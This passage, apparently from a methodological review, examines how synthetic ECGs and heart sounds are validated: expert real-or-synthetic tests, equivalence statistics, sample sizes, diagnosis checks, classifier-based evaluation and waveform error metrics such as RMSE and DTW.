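Readers can also change their thresholds. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes how observers adjust them according to what they gain from a correct detection and lose from a false alarm. A cardiologist will accept more ECGs as real when expecting mostly real patients than when rewarded for each fake caught, but d′ should stay about the same.

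Some of the same researchers had described a test of synthetic Brugada ECGs a year earlier, in *Introducing a Comprehensive Framework for Synthetic ECG Validation* (Zanchi, Monachino and colleagues, 2024). They called their results "optimal", with cardiologists scoring below 50%. But the best possible result for a generator is 50%, because a reader who scored 0% would have separated real from synthetic ECGs perfectly, with the labels reversed.

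The team reports no reasons for the specialists' choices, so it is hard to say why real ECGs looked less real. The GAN may have produced tidy, typical examples of the Brugada pattern, while the patients' recordings had more noise and unusual features. That would fit the SSSD-ECG trial, where the cardiologist rejected a real ECG because of features that belonged to the patient.

### Seven readers or thousands of judgements

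Whether the 40% could be an accident depends on what counts as one observation. If the 2,244 ECGs provide 2,244 independent judgements, the 95% confidence interval for the first round runs from 38% to 42%, and chance is out of the question. If each reader is one observation, it is much wider:

$$40 \pm 2.45 \times \frac{18}{\sqrt{7}} \;\approx\; 23\% \text{ to } 57\%$$

The 2.45 is the usual multiplier for a sample of seven. For the second round the interval is 30% to 54%. Both include 50%.

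A claim about Brugada specialists in general should use the wider interval, because seven other specialists would have had different habits. Testing the same seven on more ECGs wouldn't show how others perform. Judged by the wider interval, d′ may not be negative for new readers.

The team doesn't report how many ECGs each specialist judged. Judging all 2,244 in both rounds, at ten seconds each, would have taken each specialist more than 12 hours. If the seven specialists split the collection, they judged an average of about 321 each.

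Under either arrangement, the readers' scores varied too much for all of them to have been guessing. If seven people each guessed on 321 ECGs, their scores should have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The actual figure was 18, which guessing would typically produce only if each person had judged about eight ECGs. A specialist one standard deviation below the average would have been right 22% of the time. Reversing that specialist's answers would raise this to 78%, about the same as the clinicians' accuracy on MedalCare-XL's healthy hearts.

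The other standard deviations in the table support this, because they imply that readers who recognised more of the real ECGs also recognised more of the synthetic ones. In the first round, accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 points. Assuming that each reader saw about as many real ECGs as synthetic ones, the published spreads would give about 14 points if the two recognition rates were unrelated, and a maximum of 18.5 if they rose and fell together. If the readers had differed only in how readily they called an ECG real, those who recognised more real ECGs would have recognised fewer synthetic ones, and the two effects would largely have cancelled in their accuracy. Seven readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is what one would expect if some specialists saw a difference between real and synthetic ECGs and labelled it backwards.

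In the repeat round, Cohen's kappa between each reader's first and second answers ranged from −0.12 to 0.80. The specialist with the lowest kappa agreed with their own earlier answers slightly less than chance would predict, which is consistent with guessing. The specialist with the highest gave mostly the same answers both times, and must have been using something in the ECGs or remembering them. The published results don't pair each reader's kappa with an accuracy, so nobody can check whether that specialist's answers were mostly wrong.

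Average accuracy can hide individual readers who reliably tell real from synthetic. In *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs*, Jang, Bae and colleagues (2023) gave six radiologists two sets of 200 chest X-rays. Average accuracy was 67% in the first set and 70% in the second, but individual scores ranged from 46% to 91%, and one radiologist reached 91% both times. Jang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that radiologists couldn't distinguish the synthetic images, partly because agreement between the readers was poor. Their data contradict this, since one reader scoring 91% on 200 images is enough to prove that the images contain visible clues, even if the other five miss them. Readers also split in a blinded test of simulated electrograms (recordings from inside the heart). According to *Generation of Realistic Synthetic Electrograms for Atrial Fibrillation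 Analysis*, two of the five specialists could not reliably tell real signals from synthetic ones.

Jang and colleagues used a suitable statistical model for part of their analysis, a logistic regression with separate random effects for the reader and the image. These account for differences in how skilled the readers are and how difficult the images are. Anyone can fit such a model if a study publishes every answer with a code for the reader and the patient.

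### Failing to find a difference

The wider interval for the Brugada study includes 50%, but that doesn't show that the specialists were guessing either. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data would then be surprising. If they wouldn't be, there may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to find it. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly treat such a result as showing no effect.

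Recent work on synthetic ECGs makes the same mistake. *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder* calls its three cardiologists' scores (52%, 44% and 44%) "statistically close to random guessing" and infers that the generated signals mimic real ones. But the test had only 50 ECGs, so a cardiologist needed at least 33 correct answers to score significantly above chance (two-sided test, 5% level). A cardiologist with a true accuracy of 60% would fall short of that about 76% of the time, so the test would usually miss a modest ability to spot fakes.

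Researchers who want to show that two things are alike can use an equivalence test, which drug companies have long used to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. They decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then test whether the data rule out a difference that large. For a real-or-synthetic test, the margin might be 5 percentage points either side of 50% accuracy. The researchers would then run two tests, one to reject accuracies of 55% or more and one to reject accuracies of 45% or less. They can call the result equivalent to guessing only if they reject both.

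*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives a shortcut, which is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. An interval that includes 50% but extends beyond the margin is inconclusive. If the interval excludes 50% but lies inside the margin, readers can detect a difference, but it is too small to matter.

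None of the ECG tests discussed here meets this standard with a margin of 5 points:

- The third round of the GenECG test, in which Bodagh and colleagues measured an accuracy of 53.3%, has a 90% interval of roughly 49% to 57%. The upper end is outside the margin.
- For the cardiologist who scored 52% on 50 ECGs, the interval is about 40% to 64%.
- The first round of the Brugada study, with readers as the unit, gives about 27% to 53%. If every judgement counts separately, the interval lies wholly below 45%, which shows a difference.

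So the data don't support the conclusion that specialists can't tell real Brugada ECGs from synthetic ones. They contradict it when the unit of analysis is the judgement, and are inconclusive when it is the reader.

The data support a narrower claim. The upper end of the reader-based interval is 53%, which counts against the idea that Brugada specialists would correctly sort more than 55% of these ECGs on average. Lakens allows this kind of one-sided test when only one direction matters. That is the case when asking whether a synthetic ECG could fool a specialist, because a specialist who sees a difference and misreads it has still been fooled. Someone who wants to use the ECGs in place of real ones needs to test both directions, because a classifier trained on them could pick up the difference whichever way a cardiologist would label it.

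The 5-point margin is a judgement, and a team might defend 10 points for a teaching set that a cardiologist will check anyway. The team should choose the margin before collecting the answers, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that the data satisfy.

### How many judgements a test needs

For a simple estimate of accuracy, the sample size follows from the width of the confidence interval. Near 50%, a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points requires

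$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

independent judgements. This fixes only the precision. It doesn't guarantee that an equivalence test will succeed, because the observed accuracy will rarely be exactly 50%, and an interval that wide then sticks out on one side.

An equivalence test therefore needs more. A formula that Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion* takes from a textbook on clinical trials gives

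$$n = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 860$$

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error allowed in each one-sided test, and the 1.282 to an 80% chance of success (the test's power) when readers are guessing. Lakens's tables give a matching sample size. The answers have a standard deviation of about 50 points, so a 5-point margin is a tenth of a standard deviation. For that margin, Lakens lists 1,713 observations per group when comparing two groups, and comparing one group with a fixed value needs half as many.

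The number of judgements needed depends heavily on the assumptions. Widening the margin to 10 points reduces it to about 215. If the readers' true accuracy is 52% instead of 50%, the 5-point margin requires about 1,700 judgements for the same chance of success.

All of these figures assume that answers are independent, but 860 answers from seven cardiologists are not. When readers differ from one another, the number of readers matters more than the number of ECGs. If the same formula is applied to readers instead of answers, using the spreads from the Brugada study (13 and 18 points), the test needs roughly 60 to 110 specialists, however many ECGs each one reads. For a rare disease, that is probably more than any team could recruit. Better instructions and practice examples with the answers shown might reduce the differences between readers, and so the number needed. Practice would also make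 the test harder for the generator to pass, because readers who saw a real difference but mistook synthetic ECGs for real ones would learn which were which.

### Easier ways to pass

The ECGs can be as dependent on one another as the answers are. The team doesn't say whether the 1,122 real ECGs in the Brugada test came from the 21 patients in the training set. If they did, each patient contributed about 53 on average. ECGs from one patient share the same heart, electrode positions and much of the same noise, so a reader who misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. A standard correction divides the number of ECGs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number per patient and $\rho$ is how strongly judgements of the same patient's ECGs are correlated. With 53 per patient and a modest $\rho$ of 0.2, the 1,122 real ECGs carry about as much information as 100 from different people.

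Data from so few patients also has little variety. A generator trained on 21 people might convincingly reproduce only those 21 people's signals, and a reader who judges one trace at a time would have no way to notice. *Enhancing rare cardiac disease classification with GAN-augmented supervised and self-supervised learning* (Zanchi, Conte and Faraci, 2026), a later study by the same group, used recordings from 87 Brugada patients.

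A generator that replays memorised recordings would also pass. The Brugada results give slight evidence against wholesale copying, since experts should call exact copies drawn evenly from the patients real as often as the originals. But a GAN that copied only a few of the cleanest recordings could still produce the pattern in the table. Expert readers can't settle whether a generator copied its training set, so researchers have to compare the generated signals with that set directly.

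A generator can also pass because someone removed its worst output before the test. If a fifth of the output is obviously broken and is removed, the readers' score describes only the remaining four-fifths, but anyone who runs the generator gets all of it. The Brugada team doesn't explain how they chose the 1,122 synthetic ECGs. A test report should give the number of signals generated, the number discarded and the rule for discarding them.

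The display also hides some flaws. The Brugada recordings had 1,000 measurements per second, in steps of one microvolt. The specialists saw them at the standard clinical scale of 25 millimetres per second and 10 millimetres per millivolt. On a screen with four pixels to the millimetre, one pixel covers 10 milliseconds and 25 microvolts, so ten successive measurements share a column of pixels and a ripple of a few microvolts disappears. Testing at this scale is fair if the signals are meant for teaching, because cardiologists read real ECGs the same way. But diagnostic software processes the measurements directly and can respond to a faint regular ripple that no human reader saw.

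Finally, readers should come from outside the project. All seven specialists in the Brugada study co-wrote the paper, and one had curated the data. That doesn't mean they answered carelessly, but the curator could have recognised some patients, and none of the seven had a strong incentive to identify the synthetic signals.

### What a pass is worth, and the case for labels

A real-or-synthetic test is better at exposing a bad generator than at certifying a good one. When clinicians identified most of the MedalCare-XL signals and objected to the T waves, Gillette and colleagues learned that something was wrong and roughly where to look. A pass mainly rules out gross artefacts visible at the scale the readers saw, such as broken QRS complexes, impossible rhythms or interference that no recording would contain. In the Brugada study, seven experts, each with more than 15 years' experience, accepted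 78% of the synthetic ECGs, which would be very unlikely if a large share had been visibly broken.

That 78% is also enough to support the team's practical recommendations, whether or not the two groups are truly indistinguishable. The team calls the specialists' difficulty "concerning" because a synthetic ECG that ended up in a patient's record or a set of training materials could affect diagnosis and treatment. They want researchers to declare synthetic data in every publication and presentation, and to mention it when asking participants for consent. They also call for shared protocols, work with regulators on common standards, and research into software to detect synthetic ECGs.

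They also propose making synthetic ECGs easier to recognise, possibly by adding deliberate artefacts. This would help a doctor who came across one unexpectedly, but the artefacts could spoil the ECGs as training data. If every synthetic ECG in a training set showed Brugada syndrome and carried the same small mark, a classifier could learn to rely on the mark instead of the ST segment. A label in the file's metadata avoids this problem but is lost when someone prints the ECG or takes a screenshot. For teaching sets, a visible caption outside the trace would remain in printouts and screenshots without altering the waveform.

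## Do experts read the intended diagnosis?

Cardiologists have recognised the intended disease less often in simulated ECGs than in real ones. With ECGs from learned generators, they have done about as well as with real recordings, or slightly better. In these tests, experts read a signal or check it against a label, and researchers compare their answers with the diagnosis the generator was meant to produce.

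### Why the test needs real signals

A diagnosis test is harder to pass than a real-or-synthetic test. A synthetic ECG meant to show an inferior infarction can pass for real even if it looks healthy, but a cardiologist will diagnose the infarction only if the signs appear in the right leads.

The answers are also harder to interpret, because experts often disagree with the labels on real ECGs. The label or the reader may be wrong, or the original diagnosis may have depended on something outside the trace, such as a blood test or an earlier ECG. If cardiologists read 60% of the generated ECGs as the intended diagnosis, the generator could be poor or excellent, depending on how often they agree with the labels on real recordings.

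Experts' accuracy on real recordings is also the target for generated ones. Suppose 100 patients have ECGs labelled "inferior infarction". In 60 of them the Q waves are obvious, and cardiologists always recognise the disease. In the other 40 the signs are faint, and cardiologists recognise only a quarter. They would read 70 of the 100 correctly, and should also read 70% correctly from a generator that reproduced these patients faithfully. If they read 95% of the generated ECGs correctly, only about 7 in 100 would have faint signs, instead of 40.

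The format of the test also affects how easy it is to score well. A reader who has to pick one diagnosis from a list of eleven will rarely be right by luck, but one who only has to accept or reject a given label can score 100% by always accepting. Researchers can guard against this by attaching wrong labels to some of the ECGs and counting how many the reader rejects. Neither of the two accept-or-reject studies below reports doing so.

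### Diseases in a simulated heart

In their second test of MedalCare-XL, which covered five conditions, Gillette and colleagues also asked the two cardiologists for a diagnosis. The cardiologists chose from eleven labels: the five conditions, five other disorders and "normal".

The two cardiologists named the right condition in 62 of 100 readings of real ECGs and 39 of 100 readings of simulated ones. Both read the same ECGs, so these readings aren't independent. But even if their answers had been identical, leaving 50 independent readings per group, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

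The cardiologists also made different kinds of mistakes on real and simulated ECGs. They often read real ECGs of infarction, first-degree atrioventricular block or an enlarged left atrium as normal, so they had missed a sign or thought it too faint to matter. They often read simulated bundle branch blocks as infarctions, so they had seen signs of the wrong disease.

Gillette and colleagues simulated a bundle branch block by switching off every point where the electrical signal normally enters one ventricle. The label was therefore certain, but a reader could still misinterpret the trace. In some of the right bundle branch blocks, leads I and aVL had large Q waves, and lead V1 pointed mostly downwards instead of showing the late upward peak usually seen in patients. They accept that this combination could indicate an anterior infarction. They suggest that the simulation leaves out changes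 that accompany these blocks in patients, such as slower conduction through the heart muscle.

The cardiologists diagnosed infarction and first-degree atrioventricular block more accurately from the simulated ECGs than from the real ones. Gillette and colleagues think the simulated versions may have been too simple. For example, they simulated atrioventricular block by setting the interval before the QRS complex to more than 200 milliseconds, without adding the other heart problems a patient might have. The overall scores of 39% and 62% don't show these differences between diseases, so a diagnosis test should give separate results for each disease.

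*Style translation of simulated ECGs to realistic ECGs with generative adversarial networks* (2026) aims to make simulated ECGs look more natural, on the premise that "content is correct, style is artificial". The findings above also challenge that premise, because the content of the bundle branch blocks in MedalCare-XL was often misleading. Changing only the style would leave that error in place.

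### ECGs checked against their labels

The cardiologist who judged 22 pairs of ECGs for Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff first had to decide whether each trace fitted its PTB-XL statements. The cardiologist accepted 15 of the 22 synthetic ECGs (68%) but only 10 of the 22 real ones (45%). Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff conclude that the synthetic ECGs match their labels very well. Their appendix gives the verdicts for each pair:

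| Which ECG fitted its statements | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 5 |
| Only the synthetic one | 10 |
| Only the real one | 5 |
| Neither | 2 |

Only the 15 pairs with different verdicts help to compare the two groups, and they split ten to five. If neither group fitted its labels better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show that the synthetic ECGs fitted their labels better, but it is evidence that they didn't fit much worse, at least for one reader and the most common labels.

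The low score for real ECGs is more surprising. The cardiologist rejected a real recording labelled simply "normal" and another labelled with atrial fibrillation. Some of the labels may have been wrong, and some combined several statements, all of which the recording had to match.

Doubts about the labels may also have affected the real-or-synthetic verdicts that followed. Of the ten ECGs that the cardiologist called synthetic, seven had failed the label check (four of them real), compared with 12 of the other 34. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a real ECG with a doubtful label can look fake. Using different readers for the two questions would avoid the problem.

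Lai and colleagues also used a label check for DiffuSETS, generating 100 ECGs from text reports in MIMIC-IV-ECG. Experts judged that 76% matched every statement in their report. This is a demanding standard because one report can contain several findings. One of the team's examples lists atrial fibrillation with extra beats, a conduction block, an infarction of unknown age, a thickened ventricle and changes to the ST segment and T wave, and ends with "Abnormal ECG". A generator that gets each of six statements right 95.5% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right only 76% of the time.

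Lai and colleagues don't describe any real ECGs in this test, so the 76% has no baseline. Real ECGs might well have scored lower, because the reports in MIMIC-IV-ECG came from ECG machines. If those reports have an error rate anywhere near the 39% that Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz cite for automatic interpretations, real ECGs would match their own reports less often than the generated ones did.

An earlier test of text-to-ECG generation had the same gap. In *Text-to-ECG* (2023), Chung, Kim and colleagues had three cardiologists rank ECGs from three generators by how well each fitted a report. Their own generator, Auto-TTE, came first. But a ranking only identifies the best of the three, and even Auto-TTE's ECGs could have failed to match the report most of the time.

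### Rhythms from GANs and public image generators

Mahmood's 2026 poster from Liverpool John Moores University, *From Generation to Clinical Validation*, describes a larger test that used real ECGs as a control. Nine clinicians classified 186 ECGs, some real and some generated by GANs, as sinus rhythm (the normal heartbeat) or arrhythmia, without knowing which ECGs were real. Their mean accuracy was 0.737 ± 0.043 on real ECGs and 0.741 ± 0.058 on synthetic ones.

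Mahmood reports no significant difference, which alone is weak evidence of similarity. But the averages come close to passing an equivalence test. If the ± figures are standard deviations between clinicians, and each clinician's two scores are unrelated, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +5 percentage points. That would just fit within a 5-point margin, but the interval describes how other clinicians would do on these same ECGs, not on new ones.

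The question was broad, however, and the clinicians answered it reliably only for sinus rhythms. They recognised 94.7% of the synthetic sinus rhythms and 91.3% of the real ones, but they must have done much worse on arrhythmias, because their overall accuracy was about 74%. If each group was half sinus rhythm and half arrhythmia, they recognised only about 54% of the synthetic arrhythmias and 56% of the real ones. The GANs produced convincing normal rhythms, but the test provides less evidence about the abnormal ones, which are usually the reason for generating synthetic ECGs.

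Image generators for the general public did far worse. Kamalanathan (2026), in *Are AI-generated electrocardiograms clinically accurate?*, reports a test of Bard, Bing Image Creator and DALL-E. The researchers asked each service for four ECGs of each of ten rhythms. Three doctors, including a cardiologist, read the 113 usable images without knowing the intended rhythm. Their agreed diagnosis matched the requested rhythm for 37 images (32.7%), and about a quarter of the images were uninterpretable.

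Even 32.7% overstates performance, because Bard mostly retrieved existing images instead of generating new ones. Its images matched the request 84.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Bing and 10% for DALL-E. Drawing one of the ten rhythms at random would also score 10%. Bard's retrieved images served as an accidental control, showing that the doctors could recognise these rhythms when they were drawn correctly. Google dropped the Bard name in early 2024, so the results are for products now several generations old.

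| Study | Readers' task | Generated ECGs | Real ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillette and colleagues | Choose from 11 labels | 39% correct | 62% correct |
| Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff | Accept or reject the given labels | 68% accepted | 45% accepted |
| Lai and colleagues | Check every statement in a report | 76% matched | No control described |
| Mahmood | Sinus rhythm or arrhythmia | 74.1% correct | 73.7% correct |
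| Kamalanathan | Name the rhythm | 10% (DALL-E) and 12.5% (Bing) matched | No planned control; 84.5% for Bard's mostly retrieved images |

*PPGFlowECG* also included real ECGs for comparison when cardiologists looked for atrial fibrillation, but its generated ECGs came from the patients' own pulse signals.

### When generated signals are easier to read

A perfect synthetic copy of an ECG collection would score the same as the original. If synthetic ECGs score higher than real ones, as in the SSSD-ECG test, either the difference is due to chance or the generator has changed the relationship between label and trace.

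The change could be an improvement. Suppose a few healthy people's recordings are mislabeled "infarction". A generator may learn the typical infarction and leave out these exceptions, which would make its labels more reliable than those in its training data. But it would also leave out patients who had an infarction with only faint signs. In both cases the trace doesn't look like its label, and the trace alone doesn't show whether the label is wrong or the signs are faint.

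Some generators also exaggerate the label on purpose. The diffusion model in *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation* uses a common technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the requested label $y$ and once with no label ($\varnothing$). The software then combines the two estimates:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + (1+w)(\epsilon_y - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

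With $w = 0$, this is just the estimate for the requested label. The heart-sound team set $w$ to 1.2, which multiplies the label's effect on each estimate by 2.2. Guidance usually makes the examples of a label clearer but less varied.

Lai and colleagues generated an ECG of Brugada syndrome by having a large language model summarise the typical signs of the disease, then giving the summary to DiffuSETS. They report that the resulting ECG had the ST elevation and right bundle branch block described in the cardiology literature. Such an ECG could help a student learn the pattern, but it shows little about how the disease varies between patients, because the instructions contained only the standard description.

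Researchers could test whether a generator produces mostly textbook cases by having cardiologists grade how clear the signs of infarction are in each ECG, without knowing which ECGs are real. The generator has this problem if its infarctions are nearly all obvious while real ones range from obvious to barely visible. A second panel, with access to the patients' other test results, would first need to check the real labels, because mislabelled healthy people would otherwise count as patients with faint signs.

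### Software as the reader

Software can read far more signals than a panel of doctors. In 2021, the developers of Pulse2Pulse, the GAN later used in the Brugada study, ran 150,000 generated ECGs through GE's 12SL, a commercial program that hospitals use to interpret ECGs. All the ECGs were supposed to be normal. The program classified 81.3% as normal and rejected none as invalid.

The 12SL check was useful at the time, but it was not independent. The developers had trained the GAN only on real ECGs that 12SL classified as normal, so the real ECGs were bound to score 100%. They also used 12SL to decide how long to train the GAN, so the same program was used both to select the generator and to evaluate its output.

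The developers attribute many of the failures to sharp cut-offs. For example, a normal heart rate starts at 60 beats per minute, and a GAN trained only on rates above that will produce a few just below it. But slow heart rates accounted for only 2,863 of the 28,023 ECGs that failed, or about 10%. Other cut-offs, such as those for the PR interval and the width of the QRS complex, may explain more of them. In any case, a test of normal ECGs can't show whether a generator can produce ECGs with signs of a disease.

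Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff tested all 71 PTB-XL statements by training a classifier on real ECGs and applying it to synthetic ones. Its macro-averaged AUROC was 0.943 on ECGs from SSSD-ECG, compared with 0.932 on real ECGs with the same labels. On ECGs from the two GANs they adapted for comparison, it was 0.65 and 0.71. The classifier could therefore detect a generator whose output depended little on the labels it was given.

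One suggested use of synthetic ECGs is to screen diagnostic software before testing it on private patient data. Judging by the scores, however, software may do better on synthetic ECGs than it will on patients. The classifier and the generator also learned from the same labels. If those labels contain a systematic mistake, the generator can reproduce it and the classifier will count the result as correct. A cardiologist from outside the project would be more likely to object.

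Some generators have done worse than real data. Chung and colleagues generated ECGs from text prompts for six diagnoses and rhythms. A classifier trained on real ECGs had an average AUROC of 0.857 on the generated ones, compared with 0.986 on real recordings. The difference was larger for atrial fibrillation (0.824 against 0.995). This comparison is more informative than their cardiologists' ranking because it shows how far the best of the three generators still was from real data.

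### A heart-sound test that the clinicians could not do

*Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation* tested one generator with signal measurements, a classifier and two clinicians. The training data came from a public collection of 3,240 recordings, each of which experts had labelled normal or abnormal. The team cut these recordings into 16,749 four-second clips. The generator produces a picture of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time, and software converts the picture into audio.

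The team first measured whether the clips behaved like heartbeats. The rhythm score compares a clip's loudness with a delayed copy of itself. If $e[n]$ is the loudness at time point $n$, minus its average, then

$$\text{rhythm score} = \max_k \frac{\sum_n e[n]\,e[n+k]}{\sum_n e[n]^2}$$

where the delay $k$ runs from 0.33 to 1.5 seconds, or roughly 40 to 180 beats per minute. A steady heartbeat matches its delayed copy well and scores high. The best delay also gives the length of one heartbeat. The explosion score divides the largest amplitude in the clip by the median amplitude, so a sudden loud burst raises it. The medians below come from 20 real and 20 synthetic clips.

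| Measure | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm score | 0.460 | 0.368 |
| Explosion score | 31.2 | 39.0 |
| Length of one heartbeat | 0.80 s | 0.85 s |

The synthetic heartbeats have about the right rate, but they are less regular and contain more bursts than real ones. Some of the bursts may come from the conversion back into audio. None of these measures can detect disease. A murmur is often a faint noise between the main heart sounds, so a clip could lose the murmur and still have a perfect rhythm. The team warns that choosing clips by these measures may favour normal-sounding ones, because the filter can remove faint or irregular murmurs.

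The classifier did test for disease. Trained on real clips, it correctly classified 92.2% of 2,475 real test clips and 82.8% of 1,000 unfiltered synthetic clips. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because the classifier was better at recognising normal clips, which made up 78% of the real clips and half of the synthetic ones. With both classes weighted equally, its accuracy on real clips would be 90.5%.

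| Clips recognised by the classifier | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| Abnormal | 87.4% | 70.4% |

Nearly all the loss was in the abnormal clips. The classifier read 148 of the 500 synthetic abnormal clips as normal, which suggests that the generator often failed to reproduce whatever the classifier used to recognise disease.

Two clinicians could have checked whether the remaining abnormal clips really sounded diseased. They listened to 60 clips and labelled each one normal or abnormal:

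| | Clinician A, real | Clinician A, synthetic | Clinician B, real | Clinician B, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal clips caught | 5 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Normal clips cleared | 19 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 52.5% | 55% |

Both clinicians were about as accurate on synthetic clips as on real ones. In the Liverpool test, a similar result was reasonable evidence that the generated ECGs were as readable as real ones. Here it is very weak evidence, because someone who called every clip normal would have scored 50%. The clinicians missed at least three-quarters of the real abnormal clips, so their failure to hear disease in the synthetic abnormal clips doesn't show whether it was there.

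The task was probably too hard. Experts had labelled whole recordings, and a murmur that comes and goes may be absent from a four-second excerpt. The clinicians said they were not confident judging such short clips. The team had also adjusted every clip to the same peak volume, which removed differences in loudness that might have helped them.

The classifier, however, identified 87.4% of abnormal clips cut from the same collection in the same way. It may have detected faint sounds that the clinicians missed. It may also have learned differences in equipment or background noise, if hospitals recorded their sick and healthy patients under different conditions. In that case, even a synthetic clip that it classified correctly might contain no sign of disease. Testing the classifier on recordings from other hospitals would help distinguish between these explanations.

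The published account is also inconsistent about the clinicians' other task. According to the results section and its table, they judged whether each clip was plausible, but according to the methods section, they judged whether it was real or synthetic. If they judged whether each clip was real, the 80% and 85% acceptance rates would mean that most synthetic clips passed as real, rather than merely lacking obvious flaws.

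The team calls the listening study a pilot and recommends longer clips and datasets that label murmurs in more detail. A follow-up could first test clinicians on real recordings alone, and add synthetic ones only once they can reliably hear the disease in the real ones.

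## Measuring waveforms, intervals and leads

The most common numerical measures compare a generated ECG with a real one point by point, and they can give a flat line a better score than a correct heartbeat that comes 40 milliseconds late. Measuring intervals, wave heights and the relations between leads is closer to what a cardiologist does. But papers usually report these measurements as averages, which can look right even when no single ECG shows the small ST change that decides a diagnosis.

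### Point-by-point error

Let $x_i$ be the voltage of the real ECG at time point $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ the voltage of the generated one, and $N$ the number of points. The root mean square error (RMSE) and the percentage root-mean-square difference (PRD) are

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}, \qquad \text{PRD} = 100\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

RMSE is in millivolts. PRD gives the error relative to the size of the real signal, so a flat line at zero always scores 100%. Some papers report the same comparison as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. A flat line at zero then scores 0 dB, and a negative score means the error has more energy than the signal.

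Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows either trace to stretch in time before the comparison. The software fills in a table in which $D(i,j)$ is the lowest cost of matching the first $i$ points of one trace with the first $j$ points of the other:

$$D(i,j) = (x_i - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The last entry in the table is the DTW distance.

A small example shows how differently these measures behave. The real heartbeat, sampled every 20 milliseconds, is a simple spike of 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 millivolts. The same spike 40 milliseconds late is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. The squared differences from the real heartbeat add up to 2.5 for the late spike and 1.5 for a flat line.

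| Generated trace | RMSE (mV) | PRD | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beat, 20 ms late | 0.35 | 82% | 0 |
| Correct beat, 40 ms late | 0.56 | 129% | 0 |
| Beat on time but half as tall | 0.22 | 50% | 0.38 |
| Flat line | 0.43 | 100% | 1.5 |

A late beat counts as two errors, because the spike is missing where it should be and an extra one appears later. If the two spikes don't overlap, the squared error is exactly double that of a flat line.

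DTW has the opposite weakness, because it ignores delays that matter. In first-degree atrioventricular block, the trace stays nearly flat for longer between the P wave and the QRS complex. DTW can stretch the flat part of a normal ECG to match, so lengthening the PR interval from a normal 160 milliseconds to an abnormal 240 would add almost nothing to the distance. *Towards High-Fidelity ECG Generation* (Russo, Rebelo and colleagues) notes that DTW is also sensitive to noise and outliers. The distance also grows with the length of the recording. *BrainDyn* (2026), a study of brain signals, corrects for this by dividing the distance by the number of matched points, but readers can't compare results from papers that skip this step.

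### Similar errors, different timing

*A Comprehensive Benchmark for Electrocardiogram Time-Series* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the first problem with an ECG trace shifted in time and compared with the original. The mean squared error (the square of RMSE) rose from 0.281 to 1.579, although the heartbeats, and so the diagnosis, were unchanged. A Fréchet-type distance, which compares features from a trained network, stayed at 0.022. When models forecast fetal ECGs, some flat forecasts had a lower squared error than well-shaped forecasts with a slight delay.

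Mean squared error can fail to show real progress. Tang and colleagues further trained Timer, a general forecasting model, on ECGs. Its average feature distance in forecasting fell from 1.307 to 0.322, but its mean squared error barely changed, from 0.774 to 0.780.

The experiment shows that the feature distance ignores a shift of the whole trace, as it should, because a recording can start at any point in the heartbeat. It doesn't test whether the distance would detect a shift of the QRS complex relative to the P wave, which changes the PR interval. The experiment therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that the distance responds only to the meaning of an ECG.

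In *Timesynth*, Haque, Elhabian and Pettine (2026) measured timing directly. They fitted formulas to the slow waves in heart, brain and pulse recordings to generate artificial signals whose true timing they knew at every moment. Eleven models then forecast ten seconds of signal from the previous five. Families of models with similar mean absolute error (the average size of the error) differed by up to 53 degrees in phase, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. For a heart beating 72 times a minute, that is about 123 milliseconds. Their errors in frequency differed by up to 0.05 hertz, or three beats per minute.

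In this test, point-by-point error still ranked the models in nearly the same order as phase error did (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97). Errors counted as "similar" if they fell within the middle 60% of values, which is a loose standard, so part of the gap in timing may come from real differences in error. The size of the gap may not carry over to full ECGs, because the test signals had only ten points per second and no QRS spikes. Those spikes should make point-by-point error even more sensitive to small delays.

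### Which real ECG is the target?

Point-by-point error has a clear meaning when there is one correct answer. For example, a team testing noise-removal software can add noise to a clean recording and compare the software's output with the original. *CLEAR* (2026), which describes such software for wearable ECGs, reports RMSE along with errors in the slope of the QRS complex, the timing of the R peaks and the intervals between beats. It also includes a control with clean recordings to measure how much the software alters signals that need no repair.

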